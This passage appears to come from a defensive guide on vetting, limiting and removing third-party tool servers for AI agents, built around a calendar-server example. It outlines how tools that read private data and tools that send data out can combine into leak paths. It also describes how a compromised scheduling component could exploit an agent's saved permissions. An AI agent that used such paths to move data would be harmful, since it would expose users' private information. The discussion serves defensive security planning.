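| 4 | Approval | Version 2.3.0 and its dependencies are fixed. The record includes the definitions and their hash. The server gets its own key, limited to the team's calendars, and a sandbox with access to one web address. |
| 4 | Tool settings | `list_events`: allowed. `create_event`: ask each time. `delete_event`: blocked. |
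| 61 | Update | Version 2.4.0 fixes a security flaw. It also adds an optional `calendar_owner` argument to `list_events` and requests access to every calendar in the company. |
| 62 | Decision | Install 2.4.0 and store the new definitions. Refuse the wider access and keep the old key. |
| 240 | Removal | The developer stops maintaining the server. The owner removes it from every computer, revokes the key, restarts the hosts and checks the logs for later calls. |

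The reviewer asks for approval of `create_event` because an invitation to an outside address can carry private information. Before the calendar server was added, the agent had one tool that read private data and one that could send data out, so there was one possible leak path. With `list_events` and `create_event`, it has two of each and four possible paths. A reviewer who looked only at the calendar server would miss the two paths that combine a calendar tool with an existing one.

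The update on day 61 is harder to judge because it combines a security fix with a request for more authority. Refusing the whole update would leave the flaw in place. Accepting everything would let the agent read the calendars of people unconnected to sales, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre gives a calendar bot with access to everyone's meetings as an example of excessive permission. Installing the update but keeping the narrow key fixes the flaw without granting the extra access, because the calendar service will reject requests for anyone else's events.

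Several automatic checks would have missed this change. All the old calls still work, so a compatibility test would accept the update. An AgentBound manifest would also stay the same, because the server still contacts the same web address. The new argument would change the hash of the definitions, but a person would have to understand what the argument allowed.

To remove the server, the company deletes the program, restarts the hosts and revokes the key. Restarting the hosts helps clear permission decisions the agent saved earlier. In one scenario in the agencies' guidance, an attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component, and the agent keeps relying on such decisions. Revoking the key stops any forgotten copy of the server from reaching the calendars. The company keeps the record in case someone later discovers that an earlier version was malicious.

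### The cost for small teams

A small team may not have anyone with time for this work. The AgentBound study gives a rough idea of the minimum. Two experienced researchers each wrote manifests for 24 servers in eight hours, or 20 minutes per server. If a team has ten servers, reviews each update in the same time and installs four updates per server a year, the total is:

10 × 20 minutes + 40 × 20 minutes = 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours in the first year

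A full security review would take longer, since the researchers only identified which capabilities each server needed. Automation can reduce the work, although someone still has to check the manifests it drafts. Two drafting runs over 296 servers cost $99.25, or about 17 cents per server per run.

The objection is partly right, because few small teams can read the code of every server and every update. But they can install fewer servers, turn off tools they don't need, pin each server to a specific version, and run it in a sandbox with a key that has limited permissions. They only have to do most of this work once, and it still limits the damage when nobody has time to read an update. They can save full reviews for servers that can spend money, delete data or read secrets.

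### Whether marketplace vetting is enough

A marketplace can review a server once for thousands of users, and it may employ specialists that a small company can't afford. It makes little sense for every customer to repeat that work. But three catalogues accepted a server whose documentation described simulated malicious behaviour, so users need to know what a marketplace checks.

A one-time review also goes out of date when the server changes. A marketplace could review every new version of a package, but for a remote server it would have to keep checking the live tool definitions, and it might still miss a change in the server's code. Chrome asks users again when an extension needs more access, rather than relying on the original approval.

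Even a marketplace that checked every update perfectly wouldn't know which other tools a customer's agent has or which data the customer considers private. It could approve the calendar server in the example without knowing that the agent also reads mail and web pages. So while marketplaces are well placed to check publishers, code and new versions, each company still has to choose the tools, limit the keys and be ready to remove the server.
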